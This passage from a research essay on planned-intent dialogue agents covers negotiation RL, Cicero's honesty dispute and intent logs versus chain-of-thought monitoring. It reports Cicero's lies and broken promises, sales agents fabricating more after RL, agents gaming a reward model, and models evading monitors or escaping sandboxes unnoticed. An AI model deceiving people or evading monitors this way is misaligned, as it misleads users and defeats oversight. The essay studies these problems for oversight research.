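Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner fixed when they trained their bargaining agents, to stop the agents' English from degrading. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent trained with a fixed partner learns to exploit that partner's habits. They instead train both sides at once, using a method called Isolated Bilateral Reinforcement Learning, and test them on the same game of books, hats and balls.

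The two models take part in the same dialogues but otherwise learn separately. For each scenario, the program runs several dialogues and compares each agent's reward with that agent's own average:

Â = (R − μ)/σ

R is the agent's reward in one dialogue, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its rewards in that scenario. The update makes an agent's words more likely when Â is positive and does not change the other agent. To keep training stable, each agent sometimes plays against older versions of the other, and in the sales task the two learn at different speeds.

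The table shows how often agents with 9 billion parameters reached a deal over 1,000 scenarios.

| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained against a fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, first agent | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
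| IB-RL, second agent | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

The agent trained against Qwen fits the argument well, since its rate fell by 30 points when it was paired with DeepSeek. The agent trained against DeepSeek fits less well, because it did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which it had not encountered in training, than with DeepSeek. Its rate fell sharply only against a copy of itself, and two hard bargainers may fail to agree even if neither has learned tactics specific to DeepSeek.

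An agent could reach more deals by conceding more, so the terms matter too. With failed talks counted as zero, the agent trained against DeepSeek got about 52% of its maximum possible points when negotiating with GLM-5.2, while the two IB-RL agents got about 56% and 62%. When the IB-RL agents played each other, their deals gave the first agent 56% of its maximum and the second 81%. Joint training had apparently led them to a lopsided bargain that suited this pair.

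The team also trained agents to sell cars by telephone. A call succeeds if the customer agrees to be added on WeChat. Each agent called each of 500 simulated customers three times. IB-RL succeeded at least once with 89.6% of them, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained against a fixed partner and 85.4% for GLM-5.2 with only a prompt. Training against a random choice of three fixed customers did worse, at 64.2%, so varying the customer was not enough on its own. No people took part in the calls or the bargaining. Two annotators read 200 of the sales conversations, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92% of them.

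### One model in two steps

A single model can also handle strategy and wording in separate steps. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) have Qwen2.5-7B think about the situation and write a strategy that includes an objective for the next message. The same model then reads the strategy, but not the thinking behind it, and writes the message.

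Both steps learn by RL. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores each strategy for its likely outcome and completeness, and the strategy also earns credit for the progress its message makes. For the second step, the program samples several messages from one strategy and has the judge estimate how close each brings the agent to its goal, from 0 to 10. If these scores vary enough, the message's reward depends on progress:

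r = (1 + g/(10 − s))/2 when progress *g* is positive, and r = (1 + g/s)/2 when it is negative

where *s* is the score before the message. A message that raises the score from 6 to 8 covers half the remaining distance and earns 0.75. If the scores barely vary, differences between them are probably noise in the judge, so the program rewards messages for following the strategy instead.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with separate planners on Sotopia, the set of social situations that Li and colleagues used to test their vectors. Every row except the last uses Qwen2.5-7B, and the numbers are goal scores out of 10.

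| Method | All situations | Hard situations |
|---|---|---|
| No planner or further training | 6.71 | 5.90 |
| Separate planner picks from a list (PPDPP) | 8.07 | 6.76 |
| Separate planner sends vectors | 8.11 | 6.78 |
| Separate model writes strategies freely | 8.41 | 6.81 |
| RL on whole messages | 8.13 | 6.74 |
| Two steps, imitation only | 8.27 | 7.11 |
| Two steps, with RL | 8.78 | 7.65 |
| GPT-4o | 8.19 | 6.97 |

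RL on whole messages did about as well as a separate planner with a list or vectors. The two-step model did better than any of them, but a large part of its lead came from also imitating expert examples. GPT-4o was both the conversation partner and the judge, so the scores may reflect its biases. Still, the table gives no evidence that a strong speaker needs a separate planner for ordinary social tasks. Separating the decision about what to say from the wording seems useful, but one set of parameters can do both.

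Diplomacy may be different, because a program can simulate moves on the board and calculate their value much more reliably than the value of an apology.

### Why drift is harder to see

None of these trained agents published anything like the "to me to me" exchange of 2017. One reason is that a large pretrained model starts with many fluent ways to pursue a goal, so RL can raise its score by choosing among them. Another is a KL penalty on the wording. It works like the penalty in piKL, but the anchor is π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before RL. If R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy for writing a message *m* is

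π(*m*) ∝ π_ref(*m*) exp(R(*m*)/β)

The penalty prevents gibberish much better than it prevents dishonesty. To use invented numbers, suppose β is 0.1 and two alternatives to an honest message each earn 0.5 more than it does. Training then multiplies the odds of each alternative, relative to the honest message, by *e*⁵, or about 148. If one alternative is gibberish that the original model was a billion times less likely to write than the honest message, it remains extremely rare. If the other is a fluent exaggeration that was only ten times less likely, the trained model will write it about 15 times as often as the honest message.

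The sales agents in *IB-RL* fabricated more after RL, though their language remained good enough to sell cars. As judged by GPT-5.5, the 9-billion-parameter model's fabrication rate rose from 2.5% to 8.5%, and the smaller model's rose from 10.3% to 28.6%.

Ordinary drift also returns when the safeguards are weak. Sarkar and colleagues found that with too small a KL penalty, all their RL-trained models began to produce random tokens within a few rounds of training. When all the crewmates learned together, some groups learned to stay silent and vote out the imposter, who was the only one speaking. This strategy won nearly every game until the imposter could adapt. Keeping one crewmate's parameters fixed prevented the strategy from developing, much as a fixed partner had preserved the bargaining agents' English.

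Wang and colleagues had similar problems. Without the older opponents and staggered learning, their sales agent began repeating templates after about 25 rounds of training. When seller and customer shared one reward, they developed patterns that scored well with the reward model but did not make sales, and success with new customers dropped to 38%. The two-step method needed an explicit penalty for repeating word pairs from the agent's previous message.

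The evidence from Werewolf is milder. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained agents still made repetitive accusations and wrote mechanically structured messages. In blind ratings of whole games, strategy improved from 1.21 to 2.38 out of 5, while human-likeness rose only from 1.64 to 2.00. The paper attributes the ratings to invited people, but one of its checks implies that Qwen3.7-Plus supplied many of them. Either way, the agents already sounded unnatural before training, so the ratings show little improvement in human-likeness and aren't clear evidence of drift.

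### A plan the speaker writes

The equation for splitting a message's probability holds even if the message doesn't depend on the intent *z*. An agent that writes a plan before its message therefore may not be using the plan, even though it seems to have the same structure as Cicero, with the plan as *z*. This is harder to rule out when one model produces both the plan and the message.

In Cicero, a planner outside the language model chose both the intent and the orders, so the designers knew which intent the model had received and where the moves came from. About 7% of the unfiltered messages in the expert test still did not match the intent. Such a mismatch was an error in the wording, since the model could not act on a different plan.

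A diary entry, by contrast, may not record the move the model was going to make. It may be only a plausible account of what a player in its position would intend. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the standard context for later prompts includes both the diary and the current round's messages, so the model can base its orders on the messages and disregard the diary, despite the warning that it won't see the full negotiation.

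The diary is sometimes revealing. Kimi-K2, playing France, demanded that Italy withdraw two armies. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. In its diary, Kimi-K2 openly described moving an army from Tuscany to Rome to disrupt Italy's position. This one entry doesn't show that the model always records its betrayals, or that writing the entry caused the attack.

Yao and colleagues measured agreement more systematically, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to compare 1,864 Diplomacy messages with the negotiation strategies that the models had stated. Every model's messages matched its strategies at least 98% of the time. But the same model wrote both the strategy and the message, so a model with a hidden aim could write a harmless strategy and a message to match it.

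A better test is to change the plan and check whether the output changes. Bakhtin and colleagues did this when they gave Cicero different moves for England and got different messages. A researcher could likewise edit a diary entry from "I will support Germany" to "I will attack Germany" and see whether the orders change. Wang and colleagues did something similar by using different models for the strategy and the message. Their trained model gave the best results in both roles, which suggests that its strategies influence the conversation. But these were average scores, so they can't show that any particular message followed its plan.

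Training can also weaken the connection. In one of the Werewolf experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent chose its own target and got a higher reward if the other players voted for that target. It could do this by persuading them or by naming somebody they already suspected. In the second case, the stated target would be a forecast instead of an intention. Persuasion probably played some part, since votes against the real Werewolf also became rarer, but the reward is the same either way. A judge that scores strategies for completeness creates a similar risk, because a model can learn to write a thorough plan without relying on it.

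Developers could make a written plan work more like an external intent by having a program read the moves from the diary and submit them as orders, without asking the model again. The moves would then necessarily match the plan, though somebody would still have to check that the messages did too.

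## Honesty when messages come from the real plan

Cicero's language model generates messages from the orders Cicero currently plans to submit, so a message about those orders should be true when Cicero sends it. Meta's researchers described the agent as honest on this basis. Critics later found messages in the game records that look like plain lies. The two sides disagree about both what honesty requires and what Cicero was doing when it sent those messages.

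### Meta's claim and the reported lies

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that, in a game where dishonesty is commonplace, they had reached human-level performance by controlling Cicero's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team who had also worked on *Deal or No Deal?*, claimed online that Cicero was designed to "never intentionally backstab", because all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take. He added that it sometimes changes its mind.

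In *AI Deception*, Peter Park and colleagues call Cicero "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. This definition doesn't require a program to have beliefs or desires. They also hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then acts on it.

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero first planned with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if another country moved in there. Once England believed the promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed with England on a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides promise to stay out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

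In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. Another time, Cicero's computers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

### Did it change its mind?

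Meta's side has a good answer to the charge that Cicero is an expert liar. "Largely honest" is a claim about frequency, and a few bad exchanges among the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in its league games can't refute it. The later study by Wongkamjan and colleagues also found that Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did. The planner cannot select a lie, because it searches over orders, not statements.

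The critics can reply that none of this helps the player who loses a supply centre. Someone who made deals sincerely, dropped them minutes later whenever a better offer arrived, and never told the other side would soon have a reputation for dishonesty. Park and colleagues think the test is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human, and in this case people probably would.

They also reject the defence that Cicero simply changed its mind about the North Sea promise. They argue that Cicero allied with England only after planning with Germany to betray England, so it can't have meant the promise at the time.

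This would be a strong argument about a person, but it assumes that Cicero still had its plan with Germany when it wrote to England. Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it keeps no separate record of its earlier intentions. It could have planned to attack England, then to defend it, then to attack again. The order of the messages therefore doesn't prove that Cicero planned the betrayal in advance. The innocent explanation does require Cicero to have reversed its plan twice, though. Cicero can also mislead people in several other ways without changing its plan or planning to deceive them.

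### Four ways to mislead from a true plan

The simplest way is to replan without telling the partner. Suppose Cicero, as France, can support England in the North Sea, which is worth 0.20 of the final score. It can also attack England, which is worth 0.25 if Germany joins in and 0.15 otherwise (the numbers are invented). At first Cicero estimates a 40% chance that Germany will join. The attack is then worth 0.19, so Cicero plans to support England and promises to do so.

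Germany now writes an eager message, which raises the chance to 70% and the value of the attack to 0.22. The planner subtracts a small penalty for a move that Cicero's own messages have made unlikely, but the penalty is only around 0.008 and the gain is 0.02, so Cicero attacks. The promise was true when Cicero sent it, and England still believes it when the players submit their orders.

Cicero's design doesn't prompt it to correct the promise. Special rules make it contact other players during the first two game years and when it plans to cooperate with them, such as through a support order or a joint attack. A change from a friendly plan to a hostile one triggers neither rule. Cicero also runs its six conversations on separate computers, so it may write to one player from a plan it has already dropped because of another player's message.

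Promises about later turns are a different problem, because the planner doesn't choose moves for those turns. An imitation model supplies that part of the intent, and only as far as the next turn in which units move. If Cicero promises support for next spring, it hasn't calculated whether giving it will be in its interest.

Many agreements can't be written as an intent for any turn, because an intent is a list of orders and can't contain a condition ("if anyone invades") or a general ban ("neither of us enters Burgundy"). Cicero's orders may comply with a ban this turn only because its units are more useful elsewhere. Cicero will then appear to be keeping a promise that its planner never represented.

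Cicero can also say false things about subjects other than moves. It learned to give reasons, make excuses and declare friendship by imitating people, who did not always tell the truth. Only the intent model, which labelled the messages, was trained on a "truthful" subset of the data, although *AI Deception* describes Cicero itself as trained that way. The dialogue model learned from nearly all the human messages, including the lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues used keywords to sort the lies that Peskov and colleagues had collected, and found 27 false excuses and 28 cases of pretended trust or loyalty, two kinds of lie that Cicero's intents cannot prevent.

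Finally, Cicero can keep quiet about a hostile plan. When the best and worst of eight drafts differ enough in expected score, the value filter removes the worst three. If the three lowest-scoring drafts reveal an attack, the filter lowers the chance that Cicero sends one of them from 37.5% to zero. If the five lowest-scoring drafts reveal it, the chance falls from 62.5% to 40%.

Brown and colleagues say they designed this filter so that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs". It ranks drafts by what the recipient would do after reading them, with no term for whether the recipient would then believe something true. Earlier bargaining agents that chose messages by simulated results produced misleading restatements of deals. Cicero's filter creates less pressure to mislead because it chooses at random among the five surviving drafts. But it makes silent replanning worse because it tends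 to remove honest corrections such as "I'm no longer going to support you".

### When the controls fail

Those four problems can occur even when every part of Cicero works as intended. The language model also sometimes contradicts its intent by mistake. In the team's test of the filter for such drafts, seven contradictions would have remained among about 760 messages, or 0.9%. At Cicero's average of 128 messages per game, that is roughly one contradiction per game, though an estimate based on only seven cases is very rough.

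The training labels may have caused some of these errors. The team had tried to avoid labelling friendly messages with attacks, but the intent model's input included all of the sender's conversations. If a person playing France plotted an attack with Germany and then reassured England, the plot could have made the model more likely to label the reassuring message with the attack. The labels did well in the team's test, but messages sent during a plot are probably among the hardest to label correctly.

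### Explaining the reported cases

| What Cicero did | Likeliest explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to defend England in the North Sea | A conditional promise outside the intent, or two changes of plan | The intent behind each message to England and Germany |
| Agreed to a demilitarised zone, then proposed an attack | A new plan, or a ban that was never in the intent | The intents before and after the agreement, and the final orders |
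| Attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement | A promise about later turns that the planner never considered | The intent when Cicero agreed, and its plans on each later turn |
| Said it had expected Russia to betray it | A reason imitated from human players | The planner's prediction for Russia on that turn |
| Said it was on the phone with its girlfriend | An excuse imitated from human players | Nothing more, because no order could produce this message |

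The log of intents would be most useful for the North Sea case. If the intent behind the promise included an order to support England, the promise was sincere and Cicero changed its plan twice. If Cicero's orders that turn had nothing to do with the North Sea, the promise came from imitation rather than from the planner.

The log might instead show that Cicero was already planning to attack England when it made the promise. That would come closest to what Park and colleagues call premeditated deception. Even then, the planner would have chosen only the attack, and the language model would have written the reassuring words contrary to its instructions. The rejected drafts would also show whether Cicero wrote a warning to England that the filters removed.

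In the transcript, Cicero told Germany that England thought it had France's support. The language model reads all six of Cicero's conversations and could have written this from the text alone, but the remark makes the case look worse because it sounds like a schemer keeping track of a victim's beliefs.

Cicero's explanation to Russia might be accurate. The planner predicts what other players will do, and it may have predicted an attack. But the language model receives only the planned orders, not the predictions or calculations behind them, so it could give the planner's real reason only by guessing.

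The excuse about a girlfriend is the clearest case. The team's list of blocked phrases was meant to stop Cicero from talking about a personal life it didn't have, but this excuse evidently got past it. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem more human, but that doesn't explain why Cicero wrote it. Their definition of deception still covers the lie, because they count imitating text as an outcome that a system can pursue instead of truth.

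### Three meanings of honesty

People who argue about Cicero tend to mix up three standards: saying what you currently plan to do, keeping your promises, and not causing false beliefs. A speaker can meet any one of these and fail the other two. In the invented example, France described its plan truthfully, then broke its promise and left England with a false belief.

Cicero's design does much to meet the first standard, but only for its own orders on the current turn. This is still an achievement, because a model that only imitated people would have copied their lies about their moves.

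The design encourages Cicero to keep its promises but does not guarantee that it will. The small penalty for unexpected moves favours what Cicero has said when a decision is close, but any sizeable gain overrides it. Lewis's statement that Cicero never intentionally backstabs is true only if an intention can end as soon as the next message arrives. Most people expect an intention to last longer than that, or at least expect to be told when it has changed.

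Cicero does not meet the third standard. It can leave old promises uncorrected, and its value filter selects messages for their effect on beliefs without regard to truth. Its opponents in the league also thought it was a person, and every ordinary message helped maintain that false belief. The researchers decided not to tell them, and no change to the intents would have altered that decision.

It is therefore fair to call Cicero "largely honest" about its current orders, and defensible to call it that about its promises when compared with human players, but the description is wrong if it also covers the beliefs Cicero leaves people with.

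A developer could reduce the problem of silent replanning with calculations that Cicero already makes. In Bakhtin and colleagues' design, the planner uses Cicero's conversation with each partner to compute an anchor policy for Cicero itself, which is roughly what that partner has reason to expect Cicero to do. After each change of plan, the program could compare this policy with its new orders and send the partner a correction if they differed too much. Cicero would then warn many of the players it was about to attack, and it would probably win less often.

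### Flagging promises that are tempting to break

The lie detector that Wongkamjan and colleagues built uses Cicero's value function to protect the recipient of an offer. Let *i* be the recipient and *j* the sender. Write â for the moves in the proposal and *a* for what each player would otherwise do. With *u* as the expected score, their three measures are

Bait = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(a_i, â_j)

Switch = u_i(â_i, â_j) − u_i(â_i, a_j)

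Edge = u_j(â_i, a_j) − u_j(a_i, a_j)

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. Switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the deal, and edge is what the sender gains if the deception works. In one example, Austria begs Italy to support Austria's unit in Serbia, while secretly planning to move into Trieste. Italy would otherwise attack Vienna. Bait is 0.054, switch 0.102 and edge 0.011, so Italy would lose more from a betrayal than it would gain from an honest deal.

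The high precision mentioned earlier comes from only 20 flagged messages, 19 of which were lies. The classifier missed the other 61 lies in the test, so its recall was 0.238. Human players had a recall of 0.203 and a precision of 0.252, so the classifier caught about as large a share of the lies with far fewer false accusations.

Precision was lower on games from webDiplomacy, where human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the classifier's flags. The classifier also depends on a program that translates proposals into moves. Of the 61 lies the classifier missed, 41 contained no proposal that the program could translate.

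Its one false alarm in the first test was a deal that Germany offered Russia. Germany could have profited from breaking the deal but kept its word. The three measures detect the temptation to break a deal, whether or not the sender is lying. This could make them useful for an agent like Cicero, which often means its promises but may later break them. A developer could run the same calculation on Cicero's drafts and block any promise that it would soon have a good reason to break. The calculation wouldn't stop other lies, such as inventing a girlfriend, and it couldn't help when Cicero stops writing to a player, because there would be no message to check.

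### Training against false beliefs

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. In one of their four tasks, a language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come and see a house. The seller knows the true facts about the house, and another model estimates what the buyer believes about them. If φ is the list of facts, each 0 or 1, and b_0 and b_n are the buyer's beliefs before and after *n* messages from the seller, then

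belief misalignment = (1/*n*)(‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖)

where ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences over all the facts. Suppose the house has no garage, and two messages raise the buyer's belief in a garage from 0.5 to 0.9 (invented numbers). If nothing else changes, the misalignment is 0.4/2 = 0.2. A negative value means that the buyer ended up better informed.

The measure can count a true statement as deceptive if it leaves the buyer with less accurate beliefs. In a test with 60 dialogues, its correlation with human ratings of deception was 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures, such as counting false statements.

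The team then used RL to train the seller in the house task, penalizing misalignment. The table shows some of the results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Base model, before any tuning | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitation of filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
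| RL against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 to 0.11. However, the RL model started from the base model, and the reduction relative to that model is 74%. Neither percentage is a reduction in the number of lies the seller told. The original measure can be negative, so any percentage depends on which value is rescaled to zero.

The paper describes the loss in task performance as insignificant, but the reward fell by about a quarter. Imitating filtered dialogues (presumably the less deceptive ones) roughly halved the misalignment of the instruction-tuned model with almost no loss of reward, which looks like a better tradeoff for many uses. Prompting a model to be truthful was unreliable. A 70-billion-parameter Llama prompted this way had a misalignment of 0.75, higher than that of any seller in the table.

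The team trained the seller on one task with simulated buyers and tested it with the same measure used in training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the seller learning how the model that estimates beliefs behaves. Real buyers would also be more suspicious than these, since the prompts gave the simulated buyers no reason to suspect deception.

The measure also doesn't count some omissions. A seller who never mentions a damp basement doesn't change the buyer's belief about it, so the omission adds nothing to the score. In Diplomacy, if a developer treated the final orders as the facts, a promise that Cicero made sincerely and then abandoned would count as misleading, because the recipient would end the turn believing in the wrong move.

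### Punishing broken agreements

The incentive to break a promise also depends on how other players respond. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind studied this in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022), using Diplomacy agents that make formal contracts instead of talking. A contract lists the moves each side may play next turn, so anyone can tell from the moves alone whether a player has broken it. Under a peace contract, for example, neither player may move into a province the other occupies or enter the other's supply centres.

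When contracts were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't communicate. The team then let some agents break their contracts. Even those that used a simple method to decide when to break them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

To counter this, Kramár and colleagues made the other agents retaliate against anyone who broke a contract. When most players retaliated, the simple contract-breakers won less often than agents that kept their contracts. A contract-breaker that adapted to these opponents learned to break contracts very rarely, but it still kept a slight advantage. Retaliating also hurts the agents that do it, so agents that keep learning may gradually stop.

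Retaliation alone would not have made Cicero keep its promises. It practised without conversation, so it could not learn how breaking a promise would harm its position over several years of play. Adam Lerer, a Cicero co-author, has written that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging this long-term harm. To learn this, an agent would have to practise in games where other players make agreements, remember who broke them and respond.

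In free conversation, agents that punish broken promises would also need a reliable way to recognise them. About half the broken commitments flagged in the study of Cicero's games with people were false alarms, so an agent that retaliated after every flag would often punish an honest ally.

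## Uses for oversight and for manipulation

A dialogue agent that speaks from planned intents must choose the purpose of each message in advance, so its developers can record, check and restrict that purpose before the message reaches a person. But people who want an agent to pursue a harmful goal can use the same control.

The safety case consists of four claims, and each depends on a different condition.

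| Claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| A supervisor can read the intent before the message goes out | The intent is readable and the agent can't alter the record |
| A developer can remove forbidden intents | The speaker doesn't express them under some other intent |
| Reward can improve decisions without affecting the language | The planner doesn't learn to exploit the speaker's habits |
| A developer can trace a failure to the planner or the speaker | The intent covers the part of the message that went wrong |

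### Reading the intent before the message

Cicero's intents are easy to read because they are ordinary Diplomacy orders. It sent an average of 73 messages per hour of play in the 2022 league, too many for a person to approve during five-minute turns. A program could check them instead, for instance by blocking every friendly message to a player Cicero was about to attack. This kind of check fails for systems whose intents are learned codes or vectors.

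The record also has to be protected from the agent. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat the systems that record and display an agent's activity as critical to security, because a log is useless against an agent that can edit it. Cicero's planner could only choose orders, so it could not tamper with files. A planner built from a language model with access to its operator's computers might be able to. For now this is mostly a precaution. Rein notes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence, and that current systems still seem bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers.

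### A sales agent that may not claim scarcity

Deleting a forbidden intent from the planner's list may not stop the agent from expressing it. Suppose a shop's agent sells bicycles, and its planner chooses from intents such as "describe a bicycle", "offer a discount", "ask for a decision" and "claim scarcity". The shop has plenty of stock, so a developer deletes "claim scarcity". The planner then picks "ask for a decision", but the speaker still implies scarcity by writing, "I'd hate for you to miss this one, so could you let me know today?"

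Nothing in that message is false, but many buyers would conclude that the bicycle is about to sell out. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, uses the term "pragmatic distortion" for this kind of framing, which implies more than the words literally state. The speaker doesn't need to plan to mislead anyone. It may have learned from human sales talk that requests for a decision tend to come with hints like this.

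The equation for splitting a message's probability explains why the ban fails. Let *S* be the set of messages that imply scarcity and *A* the set of intents still allowed. Then

P(*S* | *c*) = Σ_{z∈A} P(*S* | *c*, *z*) P(*z* | *c*)

Deleting an intent removes one term from this sum. The total reaches zero only if the speaker never implies scarcity under the remaining intents. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

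| Intent | Messages that imply scarcity | Chosen before the ban | Chosen after the ban | Chosen after further RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim scarcity | 100% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for a decision | 30% | 20% | 22% | 55% |
| Anything else | 2% | 70% | 78% | 45% |
| **All messages that imply scarcity** | | **17.4%** | **8.2%** | **17.4%** |

At first the ban roughly halves how often the agent implies scarcity. But if hints of scarcity sell bicycles, a planner trained on sales will choose "ask for a decision" more often because that intent leads to more sales. In the last column, the agent implies scarcity as often as it did before the ban, even though the speaker's parameters haven't changed and the forbidden intent never appears in the log.

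In *IB-RL*, telephone sales agents fabricated more when RL changed their wording. Freezing the speaker prevents this and protects grammar well, but reward can still affect what the agent says, because the planner can learn which permitted intents bring out whichever of the speaker's habits earn the most reward.

A frozen speaker makes the problem easier to measure. The percentages in the second column stay about the same while the planner trains, provided the conversations remain similar. A developer can therefore generate a few hundred messages from each intent beforehand, count the misleading ones, and rewrite or delete the worst intents. A richer intent, such as "ask for a decision, 40 in stock, no deadline", would also help, because a checking program could compare the message with the facts. Such checks still miss some misleading messages. A filter with the same recall as Cicero's intent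 check (65%) would reduce the 8.2% to about 3%.

### Banning tactics and hiding the goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that bears on how much a list of banned tactics would achieve against real manipulation. In the trial, 233 people made hypothetical financial or emotional decisions, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They discussed the scenarios with a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or an assistant with the same kind of aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

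The tactics made almost no difference to what people chose. In the emotional scenarios, 42.3% of people switched to a harmful option after talking to the assistant with only a hidden aim, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% with the neutral assistant. In the financial scenarios, about 60% switched with either manipulative assistant. The neutral rate there is 28.3% in the paper's results and 35.8% in its abstract, both well below 60%.

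The assistant with the tactics used urgency in 3.0% of its replies about money and fabricated information in 3.9%. It used pleasant feelings (29.8%) and diversion (23.1%) far more often, so a developer who had banned urgency would have changed very little.

These results support a different use of the split, in which a developer withholds the hidden aim from the speaker, much as Yarats and Lewis withheld the bargaining agent's values from its text generator. In both manipulative conditions, the model that wrote the messages had access to the aim. A speaker that isn't told which product earns the shop a commission has less information to use in choosing slanted phrases. It may still guess the aim, since a model told to ask a customer for a decision can easily infer that it is selling something.

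### Tracing a failure

Some faults clearly belong to the speaker. Bakhtin and colleagues noticed that Cicero tended to overuse "he", "him" and "his" for other players. In the human messages it had learned from, 75% of the pronouns they counted were masculine and 1% were feminine. Intents contain no pronouns, so the planner could not have caused this.

For less obvious cases, a developer can run the speaker again from the same intent and conversation. If 95 of 100 new drafts have the same fault, it probably comes from the intent, but if only one does, it is probably a chance error by the speaker. The hint about the bicycle would appear in about 30 drafts, which makes it hard to attribute to either one alone. The speaker wrote the hint, but the planner had learned to choose that intent partly because it sometimes led to such hints.

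The intent log is least useful for the parts of a message that the intent leaves open, such as Cicero's excuse about a girlfriend.

### Compared with reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it is the obvious alternative to reading a logged intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers check it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says that monitoring the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says.

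Written reasoning can reveal much more than an intent. *Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. In one case, a colleague had privately told the model Kimi K3 that she would fail at a certain review. Kimi K3 volunteered for the review and claimed that it wanted to build experience in that area. In its reasoning, the model called this "a white lie, but a professionally normal one", meant to protect her. A planner's log might have contained only "volunteer for the review", which would not have revealed the misdirection.

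But a model doesn't have to write its reasoning down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

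According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests had managed problems that would take the same student about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, finds that models reason better without written steps when their base model has a lower perplexity. Developers try to lower perplexity with almost every new generation, so this one obstacle to monitoring is unlikely to go away. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

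Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. OpenAI earlier judged this ability unlikely to be a major risk, partly because it declined with longer reasoning and with further training after pretraining. The later OpenAI study found that RL and model-generated training data can increase it. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out content when told to, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave out content without being told to.

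Even the old six-minute limit was probably more than conversation requires. A salesperson can think of hinting at scarcity in a few seconds, so a model could plausibly do the same without writing out its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evidence that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning, but selling a bicycle probably isn't one of those tasks.

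Monitoring only a model's actions doesn't solve the problem either. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

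A supervisor who reads Cicero's intents knows exactly what the planner passed to the speaker. This is a clear advantage over written chains of thought, such as the private diaries in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which don't provide that assurance.

Training pressure affects written reasoning and a planner's fixed list of intents differently. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, earlier research found that penalising bad reasoning during RL can lead a model to misbehave behind innocent-looking reasoning. If a developer deletes an intent from a planner's fixed list, the planner can't keep using it in disguise. It can only choose another intent that has the same effect, and the developer can test for that in advance.

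### When the planner is a large language model

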